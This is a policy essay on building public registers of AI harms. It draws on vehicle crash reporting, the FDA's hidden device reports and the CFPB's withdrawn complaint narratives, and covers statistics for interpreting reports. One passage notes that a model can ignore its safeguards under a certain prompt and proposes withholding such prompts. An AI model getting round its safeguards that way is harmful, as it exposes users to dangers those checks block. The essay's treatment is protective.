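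Secrecy around evidence is a bigger problem. Companies hand over internal documents during lawsuits, often under a court order that bars the other side from sharing them. Reuters reported in 2019 that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of the 115 largest groups of federal product-liability cases over two decades. For AI, such evidence could include the safety alerts that a chatbot triggered before a user's death.

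Some states limit this secrecy. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 forbids courts from concealing a "public hazard", and private agreements that conceal one are unenforceable. A Texas court rule from the same year presumes that court records are open, including some unfiled settlements and evidence that bear on public health or safety. Both require someone to argue that the hazard exists, but neither side may want to after a settlement. An AI law could bar courts from treating information about a reportable incident as a reason to seal a file, while still letting judges protect names, medical details and code.

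Private arbitration can keep a dispute out of court, so there may be no public complaint for a journalist to find. California partly remedies this by requiring companies that run consumer arbitrations to publish the name of the business, the type of dispute, the outcome and the amount awarded in each case. An AI register could collect similar details about every claim of injury, whether it goes to court, to arbitration or straight to settlement.

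A settlement should therefore change only one line of the public entry, from "claim pending" to "claim settled". The rest of the entry should stay, because the firm paid only to end the claim.

### How far each reason for secrecy goes

**Candour.** Firms may write less frankly if anyone can read their reports. Waymo and other driverless-car operators described events in detail knowing that their reports would be public, which suggests that publicity does not prevent detailed accounts. However, the narratives that Tesla released contain little about causes. They record that a car hit a chain or a pole, but not why the software failed to avoid it. This pattern fits the split between public facts and a protected analysis of causes.

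Under its regulation, NHTSA accepts the related argument that publication could make it harder for the agency to obtain information in future. That is a good reason to protect voluntary reports, but a much weaker one when the law requires the report and, as under the crash-reporting order, a company can be fined up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer fully and truthfully.

A public register should withhold the details of an unfixed security flaw, but not indefinitely. Security researchers commonly give a firm 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and the register could do the same. Some AI flaws may have no complete fix, such as a model ignoring its safeguards when given a certain prompt. In those cases, the register can describe what the attack achieves and which products it affects, but leave out the prompt.

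**Privacy.** A city, a month, a time and a type of car were enough for Electrek to find the names of several people who had died. A chatbot report could reveal far more. The register should therefore publish a less exact date and place than it collects, and ask the people affected, or their relatives, what they want published. A firm should not be able to invoke a user's privacy to hide an account that the user wants published.

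Anyone who asks for secrecy should have to show what it would protect. Federal agencies already face a similar test under FOIA. In *Jigsaw Productions, Inc. v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the SEC had released the transcript of its interview with Elon Musk but refused to release the recording. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the agency had not identified a substantial privacy interest in the recording.

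**Unproven blame.** A report can blame a firm wrongly, and the firm can lose customers long before anyone corrects the claim. Company Doe convinced a judge that the report about its product was misleading. Publishing the firm's reply and marking each claim as unverified reduce the harm but don't remove it, since some readers will look only at the number of reports. Secrecy can also hurt an innocent firm. While Tesla's narratives were hidden, the public couldn't tell from the reports that other drivers had caused many of the crashes.

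In court, Tesla objected to competitors being able to assess how well its technology worked, which goes beyond protecting trade secrets such as source code. Customers need to make the same assessment. If a firm loses sales because of accurate news about a failure, the loss comes from the product's performance, and a register that withheld the news to prevent that loss would be protecting the firm from its own customers.

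Firms also tend to release details selectively. Electrek cites a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, where details came out when Tesla could point to the driver overriding the system. A firm that publicly discusses part of an incident should lose any right to keep that part of the report confidential.

### A layered record

A register can reconcile these interests by dividing each report into fields that are always public, fields that become public after a delay, and fields that never become public. The rules below set the default for each claim, so that a firm cannot gain when an agency fails to respond.

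The register publishes the public fields 15 days after it receives a firm's report or sends an outside report to the firm, but it publishes urgent warnings at once. A firm that wants to withhold anything else must, within ten days, submit a request signed by a named officer that marks the exact words, states the ground, gives evidence of the harm that publication would cause and proposes an end date. The firm must prove its case, and lost sales, embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit are not grounds. If the register has not ruled by day 15, it publishes the words unless they identify a person, describe an unfixed security flaw or would help someone cause serious harm. It must rule on those exceptions within another 30 days or mark the claim as overdue. Details of a security flaw become public when the firm fixes it or after 90 days, whichever is sooner, and the firm gets another 90 days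 only if it proves that the danger remains. Wherever words are missing, the entry shows how many, the ground, who decided and when the secrecy ends, and plainly summarizes what is missing. A firm that sues to stop publication must sue in its own name and in open court.

Rule 4 treats commercial claims differently from claims about danger because wrongly publishing a commercial detail may only lose a firm some money. If the register wrongly publishes a way into a hospital's records, nobody can take the information back. Firms will be tempted to call everything a security matter, so the register should check security claims first and fine officers who sign false ones.

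The example below is invented. Bramble, a pharmacy chain, runs a chat assistant on a model from a developer called Tern Labs.

| Layer | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Always public | Report number | 2027-00418 |
| Always public | Product, model and version | Ask Bramble, running on Tern 4.1 |
| Always public | Month and state | March 2027, Ohio |
| Always public | Delays | Bramble learned of the harm after 9 days and reported it 2 days later |
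| Always public | Harm | Hospital treatment; the patient recovered |
| Always public | What happened | A customer who took lithium asked whether she could use ibuprofen for back pain. The assistant said yes. She took it for a week and went to hospital with lithium poisoning. The assistant's check for drug interactions had not run. |
| Always public | Who reported it | The patient's daughter, then Bramble |
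| Always public | Status | Bramble confirms the advice. Tern Labs denies that its model was at fault. No investigator has established the cause. |
| Always public | Current risk | Bramble has switched off advice about medicines |
| Always public | Legal action | Claim pending |
| Always public | Words withheld | 23 words about an unfixed security flaw. Approved by the register until June 28, 2027, or until Bramble fixes the flaw. Summary: the same fault exposed other customers' data. |
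| Delayed | Details of the flaw | A message with a photo attached skipped the interaction check and opened a test account, from which anyone could read other customers' prescriptions. |
| Never public | Identity | The names of the patient and her daughter, the exact date, the town and the hospital |
| Never public | Full conversation | The register holds a copy. The patient did not agree to publish it. |
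| Never public | Trade secrets | Bramble's full instructions to the model |
| Never public | Protected analysis | The engineers' account of why nobody had tested messages with photos |

Some people can still see "never public" material. Regulators need the full report, courts can order a firm to produce its own records, and approved researchers may need exact dates and places to match reports from different sources.

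The public narrative has to mention lithium, because other pharmacies need to know which interaction the assistant missed. But lithium suggests that the patient has a psychiatric illness, so the entry gives the location only by state and the date only by month. Readers can still see how long Bramble took to discover the harm, because the entry gives the delays in days.

A firm could obey all seven rules and still write a narrative that contains almost no information. The form should therefore include questions about what the person wanted, what the system did, what the person did next and what harm followed. The register should also publish the outside reporter's account beside the firm's, if the reporter agrees. If Bramble had written only that a customer "experienced an adverse event after using the service", the daughter's account would have supplied the missing details.

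The register should also publish, for each firm, how many words it asked to withhold and how many of its claims succeeded. Jin and colleagues' experiment suggests that buyers may not treat silence as bad news, but a hospital can easily compare a firm that withholds 2% of its narratives with one that withholds 99.9%.

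## Keeping the register open when the agency wants to close it

Publication rules work only while the agency in charge keeps publishing. Two US agencies have removed large parts of their public records without needing a new law. The Food and Drug Administration let device makers file reports where doctors couldn't see them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stopped publishing consumers' accounts of what companies had done.

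### The FDA's hidden device reports

Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the surgical stapler, a tool that cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device failures, and found nothing. Yet when he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, published by KFF Health News in March 2019, explained why. In 2016, nearly 10,000 stapler malfunction reports went into an internal FDA database, while MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, fewer than 1% of the total.

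The arrangement, called alternative summary reporting, began as a way to reduce paperwork. After scandals over underreporting, device companies faced possible criminal penalties, and about 15 reviewers were receiving thousands of reports a month. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, says many were so similar that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". He proposed that companies send a spreadsheet of certain problems quarterly, twice a year or annually, so that reviewers could look for new faults and sudden increases.

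Kessler says the programme began in 2000 and that the FDA published the list of exempt devices, which was then short. Shuren, in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, says it began in 1997 and that the FDA granted 108 exemptions in all. By 2019 the FDA would not give reporters a complete list. Robert Califf, who had led the agency until 2017, told them he had never heard of the programme.

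The legal basis was a regulation that still exists. In FindLaw's text, the FDA may excuse a firm in writing from "any or all" of the reporting requirements, at the firm's request or at the agency's own discretion. The agency doesn't have to tell the public. Officials later granted other kinds of exemption. Makers of pelvic mesh could file one public injury report and attach a spreadsheet, which in one case listed 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits. The maker of the da Vinci surgical robot got a similar exemption months after researchers pointed out how few injuries the company reported.

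One exemption hid the extent of a fault that the public database, MAUDE, had helped to reveal. KFF Health News' *Hidden Reports Masked The Scope Of Widespread Harm From Faulty Heart Device* describes how cardiologist Robert Hauser saw two patients in one weekend with fractured Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart. He found five similar cases in his centre's files and more in MAUDE. Medtronic, the manufacturer, recalled the leads in October 2007, when 268,000 people had them.

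In May 2008 the FDA let Medtronic report further failures outside the public database, on the grounds that they would add no significant new data. The company eventually filed 36,914 cases, including more than 22,000 fractures. Deaths stayed public, and Medtronic published its own performance reports. But patients were deciding whether to keep a faulty wire or have a dangerous operation to remove it, and researchers disagreed about how often it failed. Company-backed studies found that 95% to 97% of the wires still worked after three years, while Hauser's group found that 88% did.

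The reporters discovered the exemptions by searching public records for passing references to them. One was a 2004 article in which an FDA official counted more than 5,100 summary reports about staplers in 28 months. Freedom of Information requests were slow, and one was estimated to take 22 months. After months of questions, the FDA confirmed the exemptions and supplied totals showing at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. Some of these incidents were already included in public totals, because from 2017 the FDA required a "companion" report in MAUDE that gave each quarter's total.

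The FDA announced the end of the programme within two months of the story. In June 2019 it revoked the last 13 exemptions and released the data from 1999 onwards. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents, including 2.4 million involving blood glucose meters and more than 66,000 involving staplers. The FDA later tightened its oversight of staplers.

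The FDA's defence was that the hidden reports concerned well-understood problems. Most probably did, but the release also included 176 reports of deaths. The programme barred death reports, except for one kind involving certain heart valves, and 59 of the 176 did not meet that exception. Only eight of those 59 appeared to have been corrected later. The FDA replied that ineligible death reports made up 0.001% of all the reports.

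Reviewers had a good reason to want spreadsheets, but no good reason to keep them from the public. According to FDA's *Exemptions, Variances, and Alternative Forms of Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices*, the agency still grants exemptions case by case, but now puts the releasable information in MAUDE, along with an exemption number and the number of events. Makers of about 5,600 types of device can also summarise malfunctions in MAUDE. A careless searcher will still count a summary of 156 events as one event.

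AI developers could easily make the same request. If a register receives thousands of reports of chatbots inventing drug doses, a developer will call the problem well known, and tired staff may agree. The staff can accept these reports in a spreadsheet as long as the register publishes every row.

### The end of published complaint narratives

The CFPB began publishing complaint narratives in 2015 under its policy statement *Disclosure of Consumer Complaint Narrative Data* (2015). Federal law requires the Bureau to keep a complaint database but does not require it to publish the narratives, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026). Continued publication therefore depended on whoever ran the Bureau. In 2018, Mick Mulvaney raised the possibility of closing the database to the public. His successor, Kathy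 Kraninger, kept the narratives and added disclaimers. She had nearly 26,000 public comments to consider, according to NAFCU's *CFPB to continue publishing consumer complaints*.

On August 14, 2026, the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing complaint narratives and the charts based on complaints, which it called "entirely discretionary". It still collects complaints, shares them with other agencies and publishes basic details such as the company, the product and the type of problem. It also promised to move the old narratives to its Freedom of Information reading room. Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives* found that eight days later the archive had not appeared, but the public search tool still returned about 3.84 million narratives.

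The Bureau gave four reasons, and Pluta, who led the team that built the database, answered each of them.

**The narratives give only one side.** Pluta points out that every narrative had a space beside it for the company's reply, which companies had asked for. He is right, but companies could only choose from a list of standard statements. Letting them write their own replies, as SaferProducts.gov does, would have been a better remedy.

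The Bureau's criticism that nobody has verified the stories is accurate. Pluta cites the Bureau's check that each writer was a customer, but that check did not cover the story itself. The criticism justifies a warning label, which the database already had.

The complaints are not a representative sample, but a complaint doesn't have to be typical to be useful. Borrowers who read one account of a lender taking the same payment twice learn what to check. Representativeness matters much more when someone ranks companies by number of complaints, and the Bureau still publishes the data for doing that. Pluta says that the Bureau never claimed the complaints were representative, and that Amazon and Yelp publish unrepresentative reviews too. The comparison is weak, because people reasonably expect more from a government website than from a shop.

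The Bureau's weakest reason is that complaints do not always describe violations of the law. Pluta answers that the database was meant to inform the public, not to list proven offences, and that customers may well want to avoid a company that treats people badly without breaking the law. Few laws specify what an AI product must not do, so the same test would exclude most AI incident reports.

The remaining entries come from the same complaints, so they are just as one-sided and unverified as the narratives. They still link a named company to an alleged problem, but readers now have less information for judging the allegation.

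The Bureau also said that publication needlessly harmed companies' reputations. Auto Remarketing's *AFSA & NIADA welcome halt of discretionary publication of complaint narratives* reports that trade groups for lenders and car dealers welcomed the decision. The risk that some stories are false is a reason to correct or remove those stories, but the Bureau withdrew millions without claiming that most were false.

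According to Pluta, the Bureau consulted nobody before the change. Before it began publishing narratives, it had issued a draft, doubled the comment period to 60 days at the industry's request, and answered 137 substantive filings and about 30,000 letters. But the Bureau had also declared in the 2015 policy that no formal rulemaking was needed, which made the policy easy for a later director to withdraw.

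By early December 2026 the Bureau did not appear to have reversed its decision, and no lawsuit or bill specifically about the narratives seems to have followed. Related disputes continue. Cobalt Intelligence notes that 22 state attorneys general sued in December 2025, partly to protect their access to complaint data. In November 2026 four Democratic senators planned investigations and legislation to rebuild the Bureau, according to EconoTimes' *Democratic Senators Seek CFPB Revival After Complaint Surge* (2026).

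### Putting publication beyond one official's reach

A statute should require the agency to publish reports and should list what it must publish. The CFPB's duty to keep a database had some force. In March 2025, while the administration was trying to dismantle the Bureau, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2025) required it to keep the database running and delete no data. The order did not mention publishing narratives, and the statute doesn't require it. Congress was more specific about SaferProducts.gov. A 2008 law requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to publish the reports it receives, including a description of the harm.

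A similar law would have prevented the CFPB from ending publication of the narratives with a press release. It would have made the hidden device reports public only if it covered everything the FDA received, including spreadsheets, and allowed no exemptions from publication. Congress could still repeal such a law, but its members would have to vote publicly to do so.

The agency should also give public notice before it exempts any firm. Notice would have worked well against the FDA's exemptions, which lasted largely because so few people knew about them. Six leading cardiologists told KFF Health News that they had not known about Medtronic's exemption, and with notice they could have objected in 2008. The same rule should apply when an agency plans to publish less. The CFPB asked for comments in 2018 and kept publishing complaint narratives, then stopped in 2026 without asking. Different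 people ran the Bureau in those years, so the comments may not be why the narratives survived in 2018, but a consultation in 2026 would at least have given researchers time to copy the data.

Officials might ignore a notice rule, so the register should also show when reports are missing. It can number every report in one public sequence and show the product and date even when it withholds the rest. A surgeon who found 84 stapler reports and nearly 10,000 numbered entries with the details withheld would have known to ask about the rest. Numbering would have made no difference at the CFPB, which announced what it was removing.

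### Copies that keep growing

Bulk downloads and independent copies protected the CFPB's old narratives quite well, since anyone could save them before they disappeared, but copies cannot include complaints filed later. They also would not have revealed the hidden device reports, because the FDA had never released them. Madris Tomes, a former FDA manager, runs Device Events, a private website that makes the FDA's device data easier to search, and she could not include those reports either. The format of a release also matters. Few surgeons are likely to open the old summary reports, which the FDA released only as compressed files, one for each year (Lenz, 2019, *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency*).

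A stronger arrangement would have several hosts receive new reports directly. Firms could send the public part of each report to the agency and, at the same time, to a university library, a state agency and an archive abroad. People outside the firms could choose to do the same. This would have kept new consumer narratives public after August 2026. It would also have exposed the device reports, if the FDA could not have excused makers from sending them to the other hosts.

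The hosts need to be independent of one another. If four hosts each have a one-in-ten chance of closing in a given year, and their closures are unrelated, the chance that all four close that year is one in 10,000. If a single foundation funds all of them, that chance could be close to one in ten.

More copies make privacy mistakes harder to undo. If a published narrative turns out to identify a patient, every host has to remove the details, and private copies may still survive. Staff should remove personal details before anything goes online. The hosts should honour later privacy requests but log each one publicly, so that an agency cannot use privacy as an excuse to empty every copy.

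### Money and the right to sue

The CFPB draws its money from the Federal Reserve, which protects it from Congress's annual budget negotiations. But in July 2025 Congress cut the maximum it can draw from 12% of a measure of the Federal Reserve's expenses to 6.5%, and the administration tried to stop the funding altogether. A judge found that attempt unlawful in September 2026, as two others had (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). A plan for mass layoffs is on hold until the Senate confirms a new director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee support a bill to restore the funding and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*).

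More money would probably not have saved the narratives, because cost was not among the Bureau's reasons. It might have prevented the FDA's exemptions, which began because the agency had too few people to read the reports it received. An AI register's budget should therefore grow with the number of reports, perhaps through a fee on developers and large deployers. But the industry could use negotiations over the fee to bargain over the register's rules, and it should have no chance to do so. According to Shuren's statement, the FDA's newer programme for summarising malfunctions partly reflects goals agreed in talks over the fees that device makers pay.

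A right to sue makes the other duties enforceable. In the 2025 case, the National Consumer Law Center sued alongside the National Treasury Employees Union and told the court that it used the complaint database to write reports (National Treasury Employees Union, 2025). US federal courts generally require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury. A statute can help by entitling everyone to the information, so that anyone refused it can claim the refusal as an injury. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim from voters in 1998, though later decisions have been stricter.

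Such a statute would have let consumer groups challenge the CFPB's announcement the day it appeared, rather than having to attack a decision that the law left to the Bureau's discretion. A right to sue alone would not have helped doctors in the device case, because they could not have challenged an exemption they didn't know about.

A law for an AI register could combine these safeguards as follows:

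> (1) The register must publish the public fields of every report, including the narrative, by the date this law sets, and no official may waive this duty. (2) Every report takes the next number in one public sequence. If the register withholds anything, the entry still shows the product, the month and the reason. (3) The register may let a firm file similar incidents together only after it has published the firm's request and taken comments for 60 days. Each incident still gets its own number and entry, and the permission ends after a year. (4) The register must give the same notice and comment period before it reduces what it publishes. (5) Firms must send the public fields to the register and to three independent hosts, which publish them on the same date. (6) Anyone may sue to enforce these rules. Existing entries stay public until the court decides, except for details that identify a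 person or would help someone cause serious harm.

### A register outside government

An acting director can't close a register run by a charity or university, but its funders can. A non-government register for AI would also have trouble choosing funders, because the companies with the most money to give are the ones it would report on. It could charge readers instead, but that would exclude many of the people who need a warning. Cobalt Intelligence expects companies that saved copies of the CFPB's narratives to charge for what used to be free.

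Legal threats are also more serious for a charity than for an agency. People generally cannot sue the US government for libel, so an agency can publish a disputed complaint without risking damages. US law usually protects a private website that hosts other people's accounts, but not what its own editors write, such as a summary blaming a particular model for a death. Even winning a lawsuit could use up a charity's budget, and many other countries give publishers less protection. A private host that accurately copies an official register is safer, because US courts give some protection to fair reports of official records.

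The largest weakness of a private register is that it cannot make a firm report anything. Kwazneski's survey showed, without any help from the FDA, that stapler failures were common, but it could not provide a total. KFF Health News got the totals only because makers had been sending reports to a regulator that could demand them. A private AI register would have the same difficulty as the news-based databases.

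Private registries can be much more complete when a regulator requires firms to take part. Edwards Lifesciences says the FDA made it track every patient with its Sapien 3 heart valve in a registry, a type of database that medical societies often run. But the public learned little from it, because the FDA let the company report the results in summaries, one of which covered 297 deaths. An independent AI register would therefore need the legal right to receive and publish individual cases. It would be most useful as a second publisher of the reports that firms must file, and it could keep accepting reports from users, doctors and workers if the official register stopped.

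## Turning reports into evidence about a product

Ranking products by their number of reports in an open register can mislead readers, because the count doesn't account for exposure, meaning how much people use each product. Suppose one robotaxi company reports 50 crashes over 10 million miles and another reports 10 crashes over 1 million miles. The first company has more crashes but half the crash rate, at five per million miles compared with ten.

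A report also doesn't prove that the product caused the harm, as in the crashes where other road users ran into Tesla's driverless cars.

### Crashes without miles

US crash data cannot show which company's cars crash more often. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to tell the agency how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. The counts also depend on how well each company detects its crashes, as the Ford cases showed.

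The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. Even Auto Innovators, the carmakers' trade group, says the data are of limited use without the number of vehicles or miles driven.

NHTSA declined to require mileage reporting in May 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism", not a way to compare technologies, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for finding defects, since one strange crash can justify an investigation whatever the mileage. But the public gets the counts without the mileage, which leaves companies free to promote their own safety rates. In a June letter, which Senator Markey's office published, two senators urged the agency to require mileage.

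Adding mileage need not take much extra work. NHTSA expects about 110 companies to spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on the order. If each spent two more hours a month on a mileage total, those hours would rise by about 14%. Carmakers whose vehicles don't transmit data would find it harder, but MITRE (2025) pooled mileage from several manufacturers, some of it collected during dealer visits, and got results consistent with earlier studies.

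Adjusting for mileage can change the apparent trend as well as the ranking. Abraham and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database's count of self-driving incidents stayed almost flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles driven in California drifted down. That decline could be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that the cars became safer. Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles, so they used the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular tools on the software site GitHub, which measures interest in the tools better than use.

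AI developers could supply much better figures, because they can count conversations. Which conversations to count depends on the harm. A chatbot that students use mainly for homework may have few reports per user about dangerous drug advice because few users ask about drugs. A register should therefore require quarterly conversation totals by product, version and broad type of use, and let a firm round them if it can show that exact figures would help its competitors.

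### Five seconds or thirty

Even with mileage data, a company can make its product look safer by choosing which crashes to count and what to compare them with. According to the senators' letter, Tesla's chief financial officer reportedly said that a car using Full Self-Driving was ten times safer than one driven by a human. Tesla counts a crash against the system only if the system was on within five seconds of the crash, whereas NHTSA's order uses a 30-second window.

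Tesla says its five-second window allows for the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take over (quoted in Koopman, *New Tesla FSD safety data*). NHTSA keeps its 30-second window to allow for the handover and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is in control. The shorter window will miss some crashes that the system set in motion, and the longer one will include some that drivers caused by themselves. Publishing both counts would show how much the choice of window changes the result.

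The senators, drawing on a Reuters investigation, list other choices that favour Tesla. The company compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with US crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. It compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features. It also relied on data that cars send automatically, which can miss severe crashes that destroy the transmitter.

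The numbers below are invented, but they show how such choices can add up. Each row keeps the corrections above it.

| Correction | Crashes per 100 million miles, system | Crashes per 100 million miles, comparison | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 120 | 6 times |
| Compare airbag crashes with airbag crashes | 20 | 60 | 3 times |
| Compare with cars of similar age | 20 | 40 | 2 times |
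| Use 30 seconds instead of five | 25 | 40 | 1.6 times |
| Add crashes that the cars failed to transmit | 32 | 40 | 1.25 times |

The system drives equally well in every row. Outsiders cannot tell how large each correction to Tesla's real figures should be, and some may be small. Koopman, a safety engineer, credits the company with counting crashes regardless of blame, but finds its definition of a highway unclear. That definition matters because highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

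Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard uses a better comparison. It compares Full Self-Driving with manually driven Teslas and reports 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes when the system is driving. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas largely removes the advantage of having newer cars, but not the effect of drivers choosing when to use the system, since they may prefer to change lanes themselves in difficult traffic.

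### Comparing the mix of complaints

Drug regulators often have reports of side effects without a reliable count of the people who took the drug. They therefore check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a product, a method called disproportionality analysis.

Suppose a register holds these reports:

| | Reports of self-harm | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
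| Chatbot A | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

The proportional reporting ratio is 4% ÷ 1% = 4. Allowing for chance, the plausible range is about 2.8 to 5.7.

A ratio of four doesn't mean that chatbot A's users are four times as likely to harm themselves. If A has far more users than its rivals, its rate of self-harm could be lower than theirs. The ratio is useful because it cancels out differences that affect all reports equally. If A's users complain twice as often about everything, both the 40 self-harm reports and the 1,000 total reports double, and the share stays at 4%.

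News coverage doesn't cancel out, because it usually concerns one kind of harm. Suppose newspapers covered a suicide linked to chatbot A, and this tripled the number of self-harm reports about A. Without the coverage, A would have had about 13 such reports instead of 40, and about 973 reports in total. Self-harm would have made up 1.37% of its reports, and the ratio would have been about 1.4, with a plausible range of about 0.8 to 2.4. A might therefore be no different from the others.

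The 27 extra reports may all be true. Families who read the story may have recognised what had happened to them, while families harmed by other chatbots had no such story to prompt them. An analyst should correct the comparison for the story's effect but still investigate all 40 reports.

Drug-safety analysts have several usual safeguards:

- They set a minimum. A common rule, which Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a statistical test that makes chance an unlikely explanation. Without a minimum, a new chatbot with 25 reports would reach a ratio of 4 because of a single case.
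- They pull ratios based on few reports towards 1, a technique called shrinkage, so that small products don't crowd the top of the list.
- They compare like with like, for example by age, sex and year. A companion app for lonely people will attract more self-harm reports than a coding assistant, even if it answers them well.
- They check the dates. If the ratio was already high for reports filed before the news story, coverage cannot explain it.
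- They remove duplicates and read the narratives, because a high ratio may come from one event or one campaign.

A low ratio can mislead too. If chatbot A raises its price and 3,000 users complain to the register, self-harm falls to 40 of 4,000 reports, or 1%, and the ratio drops to 1, although users are no safer. Analysts can avoid this by leaving complaints about price out of the comparison. A fault shared by every chatbot is harder to detect, because the ratio will be about 1 for all of them. Only a rate per conversation would reveal it.

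### Finding the group that a product harms most

A product with an ordinary overall record may still harm one group of users far more than others. Dai and colleagues argue that reporting systems need to combine individual reports to reveal such patterns. They also argue that systems that don't combine reports seem to have had little effect beyond the reports themselves.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, by Dai, Gradu and two others at Berkeley, presents a method for turning reports into evidence about a product. It compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. Suppose teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users but 30% of those who report harm. Their share of the reports is three times their share of the users, either because the chatbot harms them more or because they report more readily.

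To separate these explanations, the analyst has to set a limit on how much more readily a group might report. If teenagers send at most twice as many reports per harmful event as the average user, counting false reports too, then their risk is at least 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 times the average. In general:

relative risk ≥ overrepresentation ÷ largest plausible difference in reporting

The analyst cannot estimate that limit from the reports. If news about teenagers and chatbots had tripled reporting by teenagers but not by other groups, a threefold overrepresentation of teenagers would not be evidence of extra risk. The method also assumes that the analyst knows each group's share of users. In its basic form, it treats each report as an independent draw from the same mix of people, which would be wrong if some of the reports came from an organised campaign.

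The method's main strength is its control of false alarms. An analyst who checks dozens of groups every day will eventually see a suspicious run of reports by chance. One version of the method limits these false alarms with imaginary bets. For each group, the analyst starts with $1 and bets, report by report, that the group is overrepresented by more than a chosen factor. The odds are set so that the analyst cannot expect to profit if the group is not overrepresented by more than that factor. For such a group, the chance that the $1 ever grows to $290 is at most one in 290. With 29 groups and an alarm set at $290, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 29 in 290, or 10%. This guarantee covers only overrepresentation among the reports, and concluding that a group also suffers more harm still depends on the assumed limit.

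The researchers tested the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They fed the reports in by date, using 29 age and sex groups and a threshold of twice the expected share. The betting version raised an alarm about men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and about boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected. However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, whereas an analyst at the time would have needed a reason to single it out.

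A second test used real mortgage refusals from 2019 but simulated the complaints. The betting version needed an average of about 400 to 640 reports to flag a group at a threshold of 1.2. The groups it flagged first were 65% to 70% more likely than average to be refused despite having healthy debt levels. A faster version with a weaker guarantee did much worse in one simulation, where the applicants in the worst financial position complained most. At a threshold of 1.6, the groups it flagged first had a risk only 5% above average.

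An AI register could use the method for hiring software if employers supplied applicants' ages. The method would be harder to apply to chatbots, because their developers may not know who the users are, and collecting more personal data to find out would create a privacy risk.

### What reports on AI medical devices have shown

The FDA's mandatory reporting rules already cover AI medical devices, so reports about them go into MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports about such devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of them. (The study's text attributes more than 98% to fewer than five devices, but its own table gives the four largest product categories only 82%.)

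Babic and colleagues do not conclude that these two products are dangerous. They had no figures for how often people used either product, and the makers may have reported more diligently than others. A monitoring system for hospital patients had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

None of the reports gave the location of the event, 73% did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional (compared with 43% for medical devices in general), and 32% had no date for the event (compared with 22%). *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that finding the reports is laborious because device classifications have no codes specific to AI.

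The labels can also mislead. Makers had classified two of the 943 reports as deaths, but the relatives' accounts in both cases gave no sign that the device was responsible. Another report, classified as an injury, concerned a heart analysis that wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The maker traced the mistake to a human analyst rather than the software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label for that case. A public register should still use it, because the patient got a wrong result from the product, but should record the suspected cause separately.

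Some AI faults cannot show up in a single report. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still be working properly. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but each doctor may see too few of them to notice.

Reports do carry some information about which devices have problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43. They searched for each device in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries:

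| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Devices with reports were much more likely to face a recall. But about half of the recalled devices had no matching report or notice, so these sources would have given no warning about them. These figures also do not prove that reports predict recalls, because Ren and colleagues do not separate reports that came before a recall from those that came after.

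A striking pattern in incident reports can still be far from proof, as the reports about a surgical navigation system called TruDi show. TruDi tells surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, and its maker added AI to it in 2021. TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to a February 2026 Reuters investigation carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

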